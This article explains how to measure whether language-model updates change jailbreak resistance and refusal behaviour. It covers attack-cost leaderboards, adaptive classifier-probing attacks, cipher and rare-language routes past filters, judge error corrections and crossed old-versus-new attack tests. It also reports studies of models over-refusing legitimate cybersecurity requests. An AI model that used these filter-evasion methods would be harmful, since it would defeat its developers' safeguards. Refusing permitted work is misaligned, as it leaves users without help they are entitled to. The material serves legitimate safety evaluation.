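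|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and is a statistical lower bound. A thousand random attacks can all fail even if some combinations work. If 0.3% of all possible combinations worked, for example, all 1,000 attacks would still fail about 5% of the time. Researchers can use this reasoning to estimate the highest success rate consistent with the failures, and from that rate the lowest likely cost. Such a bound rises with the number of failed attacks, so it partly reflects how long FAR.AI searched. The true cost could be far higher than $14,000, or there may be no such jailbreak among these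 combinations.

The technical report doesn't support the announcement's further claim that $58 was enough to obtain harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. The report's definition requires success in only one domain, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5. The cheapest domain was cyberattacks, at $24. These prices apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would actually cost.

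The automatic judge probably made every model look somewhat safer than it was. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, it wrongly reported success for 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If it missed that share of successes everywhere, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. A model with no universal jailbreaks could also still answer many harmful requests, because an attack that works half the time doesn't count as one.

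The most important limit is that Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which they say would have cost too much to run at this scale. One method they left out is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which repeatedly tests a safeguard classifier to find text that gets past it. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, said the leaderboard is not the hardest possible test.

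In a separate study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method against the company's deployed classifiers, then tried the resulting text with 25 harmful biology requests. Between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got past the classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. These models are older than Fable 5, whose classifiers may be stronger, and getting past a classifier doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. But the result illustrates why Fable 5's clean score against fixed attacks doesn't show how well it would resist adaptive ones.

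On the leaderboard, the expert-guided attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and the random search found more overall. A tester who checked only biology would have concluded that the update had fixed the problem. These tests can't show whether Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are more secure than the predecessors tested, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, because none of the four had any universal jailbreaks.

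### What "the model improved" can mean

Developers often describe a new model as improved, but that may mean it is more capable, better trained to refuse, or surrounded by better filters.

Greater capability alone doesn't seem to make models much harder to jailbreak. Davies says that when he started in the field, people thought smarter models might understand the situation well enough to refuse reliably. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they withstood attacks from a public competition. More capable models did slightly better, but a linear relationship with capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). One test score is a crude measure of capability, and a comparison across companies can't separate the effect of capability from that of how much each company spent on security. Even so, a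 relationship this weak gives little reason to assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak.

Safety training can make the model itself more resistant. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of July 2026* (2026), OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, which made prompt injections succeed substantially less often. Unlike a list of old jailbreaks, GPT-Red can keep producing new attacks. Nasr and colleagues note that in earlier research on image recognition, only training that continually searched for new attacks gave meaningful protection, and mainly against the kinds of attack it searched for.

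The UK AI Security Institute attributes the recent progress to additional monitoring, safety training and faster repairs, and says that some monitors cover only one category of misuse. That would explain how the same model can take five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and ten minutes for another category.

If an update makes the model more capable but doesn't improve the filter, an attacker may be able to get past the filter by using a rare language or a code that only the model understands.

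Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards they tested came from more than a year of work on several layers of defence. Their results have some weight because Gleave, according to The Cognitive Revolution, was fairly pessimistic about such defences until recently. The layers protect against different failures, so a developer who reports fewer successful attacks should say which layers changed.

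### Rarer successes with better answers

The success rate also doesn't measure how useful the answers are when an attack works. Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, because the model has to decode a cipher or keep up an elaborate story while working on the problem. Researchers call this the *jailbreak tax*. Defenders might hope that stronger safeguards would force attackers to use more complicated jailbreaks and accept worse answers.

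Zhu and colleagues tested this with 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. They put harmless multiple-choice biology questions inside each jailbreak and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy on the plain questions. To imitate an attacker seeking the best answers, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score for each jailbreak.

When jailbroken, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6, with its thinking set to the maximum, lost 7.7%. Much of the gap comes from ciphers, which 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used. Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which doesn't disguise the question, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%.

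The loss remained on some tasks. Across all models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12% on the test that depended most on recalling facts and by 22% on the one that required the most reasoning. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety refusals lost 40% on an agentic task. Long practical tasks may therefore suffer more than single answers.

Zhu and colleagues studied only Claude models, and they assume that results on harmless questions also apply to harmful ones. Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the figures describe what would happen if similar attacks succeeded.

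Whether a rarer success matters more depends on what the model can do. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, *a* the chance that the model would answer correctly without a jailbreak, and *d* the share of that ability it loses when jailbroken. The chance of a useful answer per attempt is

*p* × *a* × (1 − *d*)

An attacker can get more useful answers from an updated model even if a jailbreak works a tenth as often. In a hypothetical example, the old model gets a task right 3% of the time and its successor 60% of the time. The jailbreak succeeds on 20% of attempts against the old model and 2% against the new one. When it succeeds, it reduces the old model's accuracy by a relative 33% and the new model's by 8%. The old model then gives about 4 useful answers per 1,000 attempts, and the new one about 11.

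If the old model could already do a task 60% of the time, the same update would cut useful answers from about 80 per 1,000 attempts to 11. The danger from a rare success is therefore greatest for tasks that earlier models could barely do.

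## How to measure the change

To find out whether an update changed a model's refusals, a tester has to send the same requests before and after it, under the same conditions. The tester needs to have the earlier results by the time the update arrives, because the developer may withdraw the old version. That means testing on a schedule, perhaps monthly, and again at every release.

Even a small release can change how well a model resists attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares three Claude models on matched attacks. Resistance was much higher in Fable 5 than in Opus 4.8, but most of that gain disappeared in the next point release, Fable 5.1. The models were also weak on different kinds of request, so a tester should keep the results for each category as well as the total.

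### What to record

For every run, the tester should save the exact snapshot name, the date and time, the system prompt, the interface, and all settings, including randomness, maximum length and reasoning. The tester should also save the full replies and any block labels or error codes.

A single setting can change results more than a model update does, as Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning setting did in the persuasion tests. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study of 15 closed models, found that attacks that adapted over several turns succeeded 44.83 percentage points less often against Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on than with it off.

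Detailed records also let researchers correct results later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments to critique published success rates because the logs from earlier work were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

Researchers can lose access to a model without warning. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) selected ten models for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* but tested only eight, because the hosting company changed its service shortly after the selection. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, leaves out closed models partly because harmful queries often led to account suspensions. Anyone planning months of tests on a commercial model should get the developer's permission first.

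### The panel

The test uses a panel of requests in five parts.

| Part | What the tester sends | What a change in the results suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | Forbidden requests in plain words | The developer has changed the refusal policy, or the model refuses more or less readily in general |
| Fixed attack set | The same requests inside saved jailbreak triggers | The saved triggers have become more or less effective |
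| Wrapped harmless requests | Sums and simple questions inside the same triggers | The model or a filter reacts to the trigger's text, whatever the request |
| Ordinary harmless requests | Everyday tasks, some with alarming words or topics | Over-refusal has risen or fallen |
| Tasks with refusal triggers | Harmless tasks on material with planted text, and the same tasks without it | The planted text has become more or less effective |

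The benchmark by Maple and colleagues has the first two parts. They sent eight open models 264 requests in 11 categories, first unaltered and then inside known jailbreaks. With the jailbreaks, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They call the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the *Resilience Gap*.

Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand them, or that the judge may have misread the replies, but their results can't show which explanation is right. Putting harmless requests inside the jailbreaks would help to separate the first two, because a model that replies to a simple sum with nonsense has probably not understood the wrapper around it.

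The main set of harmful requests should contain only those that a model clearly ought to refuse, with borderline ones in a separate list. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten questions about political activities in the set by Chu and colleagues, and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. An updated model that starts answering borderline or acceptable questions like these hasn't necessarily become less safe.

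The tester should also repeat the direct requests as often as the wrapped ones, so that the tester doesn't credit a trigger with successes that repetition alone would have produced. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 questions to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, with no jailbreak and a very random setting, 83% of the questions got at least one answer that counted as a success. The best of the 17 attacks that Chu and colleagues had tried on that model reached 88%, though with a different judge.

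Ordinary harmless requests are most informative when they come from real work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. In 2,390 conversations, three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the students' requests by the researchers' count. They refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. They also refused more of the requests that mentioned being authorised or on the defending team (21.8%, against 11.6% of the others). A panel without such words would miss much of the over-refusal that an update might cause or fix.

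Tasks with refusal triggers should run in the software people use for them, because the same file can cause a refusal through the API but not in a programming tool.

A fixed panel gets less useful with age, especially if it is public and developers can train on it. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends testing every update on a persistent set and a fresh one. The tester should also run an adaptive attack with a fixed limit, such as 50 attempts per request, using the same program and attacking model each time.

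Results for fixed and adaptive attacks belong in separate columns. In Conley and Chang's tests, single prompts succeeded against GPT-5.4 2.74% of the time, while attacks that developed over several turns succeeded 24.68% of the time. For Amazon's Nova Lite, the success rate was almost 35 percentage points lower for the longer attacks than for single prompts.

### Comparing two versions

The change in attack success rate is the new version's rate on the fixed attack set minus the old version's. The change in over-refusal is the same subtraction using refusal rates on the ordinary harmless requests. A report needs both, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero but would also refuse every harmless request.

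A small overall change can hide a lot of movement in both directions. *RADE* defines a drift statistic that captures this:

*D* = Pr[ *g*_old(*x*) ≠ *g*_new(*x*) ]

Here *x* is a request drawn from the panel and *g* is the type of outcome, such as an answer or a refusal. *D* is the share of requests whose outcome type changed. It doesn't show whether a change is an improvement, and it misses changes in an answer's content, so a tester still has to read the replies that changed.

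In an invented example, a tester sends each of 100 attack prompts once to an old and a new version of a model. Twenty succeed on the old version and 12 on the new one.

| | Succeeds on new version | Fails on new version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on old version | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Fails on old version | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The success rate fell by 8 percentage points, but 20 prompts changed: 14 stopped working and 6 started. If the update had no real effect, each of those 20 was as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, is

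*p* = 2 × [C(20,0) + C(20,1) + … + C(20,6)] / 2^20 ≈ 0.115

where C(20,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* prompts out of 20. Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test. A split this uneven would turn up about one time in nine with no real change, so the fall may be chance.

That doesn't show that nothing changed either. If the update really broke 14% of prompts and enabled 6%, the tester would need roughly 250 prompts to have an 80% chance of getting *p* below 0.05, the usual threshold.

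The same totals can be much stronger evidence. Suppose 8 prompts had stopped working and none had started. The success rate would still have fallen from 20% to 12%, but *p* would be about 0.008. A standard test that compares only the two totals gives a *p* of about 0.12 in both cases, so testers need the result for each prompt on each version.

Fixed alarm thresholds have the same sample-size problem. Conley and Chang suggest blocking a deployment if results worsen by more than 3 percentage points on the techniques or topics where a model is weakest. They based the threshold on the margin of error in their single-prompt tests, which used 2,006 prompts per model. A single technique or topic has far fewer prompts. With 100 prompts and a 20% success rate, the margin of error is about 8 points, so a 3-point rule would often raise a false alarm.

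Making many comparisons also increases the chance of false alarms. A tester who checks 20 categories at the 0.05 threshold should expect about one "significant" change even if the update had no effect, so it helps to choose the main comparison in advance.

### Sampling each prompt repeatedly

In the example, the tester sent each prompt only once, but the same model can answer a prompt on one attempt and refuse it on the next. Suppose each of the 100 prompts works 20% of the time on both versions. With one attempt per version, about 16 prompts will seem to stop working and another 16 will seem to start, even though their success rate hasn't changed.

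A tester can measure this noise by running the old version twice. If *D* between those two runs is 20%, a *D* of 20% between the old and new versions is not evidence of an update.

More attempts per prompt reduce the noise. In the same imaginary case, the margin of error on the change in success rate is about 11 percentage points with one attempt per prompt and about 3.5 with ten. An 8-point fall would therefore show clearly only in the test with ten attempts.

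A test that runs 100 prompts ten times each has a sample of 100 prompts, not 1,000. The tester should calculate each prompt's success rate on both versions of the model, take the difference, and analyse those 100 differences. More attempts make the estimates for these prompts more precise, but the tester needs more prompts to find out whether the change extends to others.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) summarizes repeated samples by their average and highest judge scores. The average is better for detecting drift, just as a single-attempt success rate is more sensitive than success over many attempts. The highest score shows how harmful the most harmful answer was.

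### How long a trigger lasts

A tester who tracks a set of triggers over many updates can report the share of once-working triggers that still work after *t* days. The tester has to define "working", for example as success on at least five of ten attempts.

Triggers also need a second test before anyone starts tracking how long they last. Imagine 100 triggers that each succeed on 30% of attempts. A tester tries each one once, keeps the 30 or so that succeed, and retries those the next day. About nine will work. This 70% drop comes from keeping triggers that happened to succeed once, not from any change in the model. Anyone who collects jailbreaks because they worked once, and then tests them on a new model, risks mistaking this kind of drop for an effect of the update.

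Some triggers will still be working when the study ends, and others will have joined it late. Their full lifetimes are unknown. Statisticians call such observations *censored*, and the Kaplan–Meier method uses them for as long as the tester watched them. At each test date *i*, let *n*ᵢ be the number of triggers still working and under observation just before the test, and *d*ᵢ the number that fail it. The estimated share still working after *t* days is the product, over all the test dates up to *t*, of

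1 − *d*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ

Suppose a tester follows ten triggers and two fail by day 30, so 80% survive the first month. Three of the remaining eight joined the study late, and it ends before they reach day 60. The tester follows the other five through the second month and one fails, so 80% of those five survive it. The estimated survival rate at day 60 is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Counting the three late arrivals as survivors would give 70%, and leaving them out would give 57%.

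A trigger that works on day 30 and fails on day 60 could have stopped working on any day in between, so the time between tests limits the curve's precision. Triggers also tend to fail together, which makes the usual margins of error too narrow because they assume independent failures. If 40 triggers stop working at one release, the tester has learned a lot about that release but very little about the next one.

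Triggers can also start working again, for example when a developer loosens a filter, but Kaplan–Meier curves treat the first failure as final. The tester should therefore keep trying triggers that have failed, and also report the share of triggers that work on each date.

### Attempts until the first success

For each forbidden request, the tester can record how many attempts, minutes or dollars the first success took. In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) counted attempts. Topol sent 60 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, unchanged to each of three small open models. Each attempt began a new conversation, and Topol stopped at the first success or after ten attempts.

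| Model | Requests answered within 5 attempts | Within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini (Microsoft) | 43% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 8% | 10% |
| Qwen3 4B (Alibaba) | 3% | 7% |

A tester who stopped after five attempts would have missed about a sixth of the requests that Phi-3 Mini eventually answered, and half of the few that Qwen3 did.

Topol also reports a median of two attempts to the first success for both Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.2. The Llama figure seems to cover only the requests that succeeded. It can't be the median for all 60, because 90% of them never succeeded. For Phi-3 Mini, 57% of requests were still unanswered after five attempts and 48% after ten, so the median for all requests is between six and ten.

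Taking the median number of attempts over successes alone could reverse the result of a comparison between versions. If an update blocked every request that used to need many attempts, only the quick successes would remain. The median would fall, and the safer model would look easier to break. The tester should include the failures in the median or report the share of requests still unanswered at the end of the budget. The same applies to cost. When Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak, they could give only a lower bound on the price.

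The chance that the next attempt on Phi-3 Mini would succeed fell as the attempts went on, probably because the easiest requests succeeded early and dropped out, leaving the harder ones. Topol suggests instead that safeguards weaken during the early attempts. That seems less likely, because the weights stayed the same and every conversation was new, so nothing carried over from one attempt to the next.

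Topol used a larger Llama model as the judge. Its labels differed from human labels on 17.1% of 749 test cases and were inconclusive on another 6.4%. Testing a request repeatedly makes at least one such error more likely. If a judge misclassifies 2% of refusals as successes, a request that the model refuses ten times in a row has an 18% chance of being recorded as a success at least once.

### Allowing for the judge's mistakes

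Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of judge errors on a success rate. Let *a* be the true rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is

*m* = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. If the two systems were successive versions of a model, the tester would report a 14-point change even though the true success rate had stayed the same.

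An update can cause this by changing the style of the replies. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely, which two judges often mistook for harmful answers. Such mistakes were rare with other models.

If the error rates are known, the tester can turn the formula round:

*a* = (*m* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

But the error rates must come from replies like those in the test. On human-labelled replies, the judge that Maple and colleagues used missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of all replies in the benchmark. It flagged only 18.65% under attack, so the formula gives a success rate below zero. The labelled replies were presumably harder to judge than the rest.

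*A Coin Flip for Safety* takes a simpler approach and multiplies the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that people confirm. The researchers used 6,642 replies from four open models that an automated judge had marked as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed with the judge on 1,437 of them, or about 22%. When the researchers tried other published judges on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than chance on average. These replies were hard to classify, since one judge had marked them all as harmful, but success rates are calculated from replies like these.

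A judge's precision on one model version can't be assumed to hold for the next. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 5% of failed ones as successes. If 30% of attacks truly succeed, its precision is 89%. If an update cuts the true rate to 3%, its precision drops to 36% because real successes are now rarer, even though the judge's error rates haven't changed. A tester who kept using the old precision would estimate the new success rate at nearly 7%, more than twice the true rate.

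For each version, the tester should draw replies at random from the run itself and have people label them without knowing which version produced them. The sample must include some replies that the judge marked as failures, because precision doesn't measure how many successes the judge missed.

### Checking that the answer fulfils the request

Judges disagree partly about what counts as success. JailMeter, the method by Huang and colleagues, counts an attack as successful only if the reply shows an understanding of the original question and answers it completely. It first removes the role-play, disclaimers and other clutter that jailbroken replies often contain.

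It does this with several calls to a language model. One splits the reply into pieces, such as a warning or a single instruction, and another picks out the pieces relevant to the original question. Two more calls score the selection for relevance (*r*) and conciseness (*c*), both between 0 and 1. These combine into

quality = *r* − β × (1 − *c*)

where β sets the penalty for leaving clutter in. The program revises the selection until the quality stops improving or it reaches a limit. A final call sees only the selected text and the original question, and decides whether the one answers the other.

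JailMeter correctly judged 97.27% of the 330 human-labelled replies that Huang and colleagues collected. Its final step alone, applied to the whole reply without first removing the clutter, was right 87.88% of the time. However, the human labels followed JailMeter's definition of success, and the other judges were built for different definitions. All 330 replies also came from one model, GPT-4o mini.

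Accuracy alone can mislead, so a study also has to report how many successes the judge missed and how many failures it counted as successes. Only 73 of the 330 replies were real successes, so a judge that called every reply a failure would be right 78% of the time, and one of the published methods did that. The judge from the past-tense study was right 69% of the time. It recognised 55 of the 73 successes but also counted about 83 failures as successes.

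When Huang and colleagues ran 11 published attacks with this stricter standard, some succeeded much less often than their inventors had reported. They attribute this to attacks that reword a request so many times that the model ends up answering a milder question than the original. A poor fit between the ready-made attacks and the models tested may also explain some of the drop.

The strict standard doesn't suit every purpose. A partial answer may still help someone who wants to do harm, and recent OpenAI models are trained to give partial answers to some requests. If testers record refusals, partial answers and full answers separately, they can calculate both a strict and a lenient rate later.

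### Detecting refusals

The parts of the panel that measure over-refusal and refusal triggers also need a judge, and many studies use a search for stock phrases. Campbell and colleagues searched for patterns such as "I can't help", mentions of policy and warnings about misuse. To check the method, three of them labelled 200 replies by hand and took the majority label for each. The search matched the majority label 80% of the time, but it marked 50% of the replies as refusals, compared with 35% for the human labellers.

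Some of that agreement would happen by luck. A program that called half the replies refusals at random would agree with people half the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The figures imply that the program counted 35 ordinary answers as refusals and missed 5 real refusals. One of its patterns was "could be used for", which a helpful answer about computer security might easily contain.

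Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published refusal rates are upper bounds, but this doesn't necessarily follow. The program found refusals in only 12.2% of all the replies, so the 200 can hardly be a simple random sample, although the paper describes them as randomly sampled. Perhaps they chose 100 replies that the program had counted as refusals and 100 that it hadn't. In that case 65% of the counted refusals were real, and 5% of the other replies were refusals that the program had missed. Across all the replies, the true rate would then be

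0.122 × 0.65 + 0.878 × 0.05 ≈ 12.3%

which is almost exactly what they reported. The same 200 labels can therefore support different corrections, depending on how the researchers picked the replies.

A change of style is the greater danger when comparing versions. If an updated model adds a misuse warning to helpful answers, a phrase search will wrongly count more answers as refusals.

### When the judge changes

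During a long study, the tester may find a better judge, or a company may retire the model used as the old one. Suppose attacks truly succeed 20% of the time on both the old and new versions. The old judge correctly identifies 90% of successes but wrongly counts 10% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 26%. The new judge identifies just as many successes but wrongly counts only 2% of failures, so the measured rate is just under 20%. If the tester changes judges when the developer releases an update, the update will seem to have cut successful attacks by about a quarter.

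When testers switch to a new judge, they should run it on all the saved replies, including the oldest, and compare only scores from the same judge. This is the main reason to save complete replies. If some of the early ones are missing, the tester has to start a new series at that point.

A judge can also change without the tester's knowledge if it is a commercial model behind an alias. A frozen snapshot, or an open model on the tester's own computer, is safer. Having the judge score the same few hundred hand-labelled replies at every run will show whether it has drifted.

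Rescoring can't fix a comparison if everything else changed too. The Resilience Gap was 19.8 percentage points in an earlier release of the MLCommons benchmark and 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn that this drop is not direct evidence of safer models, because the two releases used different models, requests, attacks and judges.

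## How to tell whether the model or the attacker changed

Suppose a company logs the jailbreak attempts on its chatbot, and their success rate falls from 60% to 45% after an update. Any of four changes could produce that fall, so the company can't credit the new model on this evidence alone.

| What changed | How the rate gets from 60% to 45% |
|---|---|
| The model | The new weights resist a quarter of the attempts that used to succeed |
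| The attackers | Experts, who succeed 90% of the time, drop from half of all attempts to a quarter, and beginners still succeed 30% of the time |
| The filter | A new classifier blocks a quarter of all attempts at random, and 60% of the rest still succeed |
| The judge | A new judge misses a quarter of the successes that the old one recognised |

Researchers who study real conversations face the same problem. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examines WildChat, a public collection of almost a million dated chatbot conversations. The chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, while users' messages remained about as toxic and complex as before. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in that period.

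Checking the users' messages was sensible because it makes it less likely that the worst users had left. But the argument still rests on timing. Two equally toxic jailbreaks can work in different ways, and a toxicity score can't show whether the weights or a filter stopped a reply. The users' toxicity also varied more than its average change suggests. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference, the change in the replies in June was −0.217, while changes in the users' toxicity averaged −0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.18. When Shen and colleagues ran the same community jailbreaks on GPT-3.5's March and June snapshots, the success rate hardly changed.

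### Running old and new attacks on both models

A crossed test can separate the model's part from the attackers'. The tester draws a random sample of the attacks that people used before the update and another of those they used afterwards, then runs both samples on both versions of the model. The judge, the settings and the number of attempts stay the same throughout. Here is an invented result for the company above:

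| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacks | 60% | 15% |
| New attacks | 80% | 45% |

The company's logs contain only the 60% and 45% figures. The other two show that the update stopped three quarters of the attacks that used to work, and that attackers then used better attacks to regain much of what they had lost.

How much of the 15-point fall belongs to the model depends on which change the tester imagines happening first.

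| Imagined order | Effect of the model | Effect of the attackers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model changes first | 60% to 15%: −45 | 15% to 45%: +30 | −15 |
| The attackers change first | 80% to 45%: −35 | 60% to 80%: +20 | −15 |
| Average of the two | −40 | +25 | −15 |

The two orders differ because the old attacks lost 45 points after the update and the new ones lost only 35. The developer may have trained the new model on attacks it had already seen. Or the attackers may have designed their new attacks to beat the new model, which would explain why those attacks score 30 points higher than the old ones on the new model but only 20 points higher on the old model. The four numbers fit both explanations.

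Averaging over every possible order gives what game theorists call the Shapley value. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use it to divide a change in a model's accuracy among several changes in its data. If *r*(*m*, *a*) is the success rate of attacks *a* on model *m*, the model's share is

½ × { [*r*(new, old) − *r*(old, old)] + [*r*(new, new) − *r*(old, new)] }

The shares assigned to each cause always add up to the total change. The method also works with more than two causes, but each extra cause doubles the number of combinations to test. Adding a filter that the tester can switch on and off, for example, would raise the number from four to eight. A change of judge doesn't require running new attacks, because the tester can rescore the saved replies.

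The −40 is a fair way to divide the total, but it is an average and doesn't describe any actual comparison. The update's effect is −35 against today's attackers, who would succeed 80% of the time on the old model, and −45 against people who keep pasting in old prompts. A report should therefore give all four success rates as well as the average.

The results should also include margins of error. If each sample has 100 attacks and each attack is sent once to both models, the margin on the −40-point figure would be roughly 7 to 9 points. The margin on the 10-point difference between the two orders would be at least 13 points, so that difference could easily be chance.

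The judge needs checking on all four combinations. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a judge makes different errors on different attacks, the weaker attack can appear stronger.

Replaying saved text also has limits. The attackers developed the new attacks against the new model, so the 80% measures how well those texts carry over to the old model. Attackers who had adapted to the old model might have done better. Long conversations are harder to replay because the attacker wrote each message in answer to a reply that the other model may not give.

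The attackers may have written new prompts because the update broke their old ones, so the +25 doesn't mean that they would have improved without the update.

In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger crossed test on a safeguard classifier. They repeatedly retrained the classifier on attacks from a program that kept collecting and inventing new methods, and they saved copies of the classifier and the attacker at several stages. When they ran the saved attackers against the saved classifiers, later attackers did better against earlier classifiers, and later classifiers resisted earlier attackers better. Kinds of attack that they had left out of the training succeeded 54% of the time against an early classifier and 26% against a late one, so the classifier had learned to resist more than the attacks it trained on.

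Huang and colleagues tested a grid of attacks and models, but it included no attacks adapted to the newest models, so it is not a full crossed test.

### When the old model is gone

Developers often withdraw old models, and outsiders can then no longer run new attacks on them. In the example, the tester could not measure the 80%. A tester who had saved the old prompts and replies would still have the other three figures, and could say that the update cut the old attacks' success rate from 60% to 15%.

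The tester could no longer calculate the average, however. If *x* is the unknown success rate of the new attacks on the old model, the model's share is

½ × [(15 − 60) + (45 − *x*)] = −*x* / 2

Since *x* could be anything from 0 to 100, the model's share could range from 0 to −50 points and the attackers' share from −15 to +35, so the tester wouldn't know whether their attacks had become stronger or weaker.

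If the company had saved only its monthly success rates of 60% and 45%, it could not work out how much of the fall came from changes in the model and how much from changes in the attacker. This is another reason to keep the prompts, the complete replies and any block labels.

Published studies often can't offer all of this. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested whether nine commercial models became more willing to grant a request after refusing a larger one. Only one of the nine model names referred to a fixed snapshot. Jordan warns that anyone who repeats the tests will measure whatever the companies are then running under the other eight names. Jordan plans to publish the prompts and the judges' verdicts but, understandably, not the replies to the harmful prompts, so other researchers won't be able to rescore those replies.

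When an old version of a model is no longer available, an open model can partly make up for the loss. A tester who downloads the open model's weights and keeps the software and settings fixed can run the old attacks on the same model at every test date. If their success rate changes by more than chance would explain, something in the tester's own setup has changed, probably the judge. GPT-4 served as an accidental control of this kind when Chu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 in February 2024, because the GPT-4 snapshot had not changed.

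The tester can also run the new attacks on the open model. If they succeed 15 points more often than the old ones, they are probably stronger in general, and so more likely to have worked on the old commercial model too. But the tester can't get the missing 80% this way, because attacks often work on one model and not on another. New attacks that fail on the open model may just be better suited to the new commercial model.

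A new jailbreak that works on the current model may exploit a weakness that the update introduced, or one that had been there for years. An outside tester can't find out which without the old model or a record of someone trying the same jailbreak on it. The developer may still have the old weights, in which case it could run the test itself.

### Telling a filter from the weights

Even a complete crossed test compares whole services, including their filters. *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of biology research prompts, found that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high with Anthropic's models as with other companies'. The paper describes this as an effect of Anthropic's whole service, which combines the model's training with whatever filters the company runs, and not as a measurement of the weights. An increase in refusals between two versions of the same service could likewise come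 from the model, the filters or both.

The form of the response is often the best clue to where a refusal came from.

| What the tester receives | Probable source | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A normal response with the stop reason "refusal" | A safeguard classifier | The policy category, if there is one |
| An error with a content-policy message | A filter that the host runs | Whether the error recurs when the tester sends the prompt again |
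| Ordinary text that declines the request | The model itself, or a filter that sends fixed text | Whether many refusals have identical wording |
| A timeout or a rate-limit error | An overloaded or restricted service | Exclude it and try again |
| An answer under a different model's name | A fallback model | Count it separately |

A program that looks only for error codes will miss a classifier's block. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the block arrives as a successful response, with the same status code as an answer. If the programmer has turned on automatic retries, another Claude model may answer instead. For about an hour afterwards, messages in that conversation can go straight to the second model without the usual marker of a switch. A tester who records only the name of the requested model could therefore credit Fable 5 with an answer that Opus 4.8 wrote.

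The policy category can also show that a block had little to do with the harmful request. One of Anthropic's categories covers prompts that ask the model to reproduce its private reasoning in its answer, so a jailbreak that tells the model to fill in a "reasoning" section could stop working because of that instruction alone.

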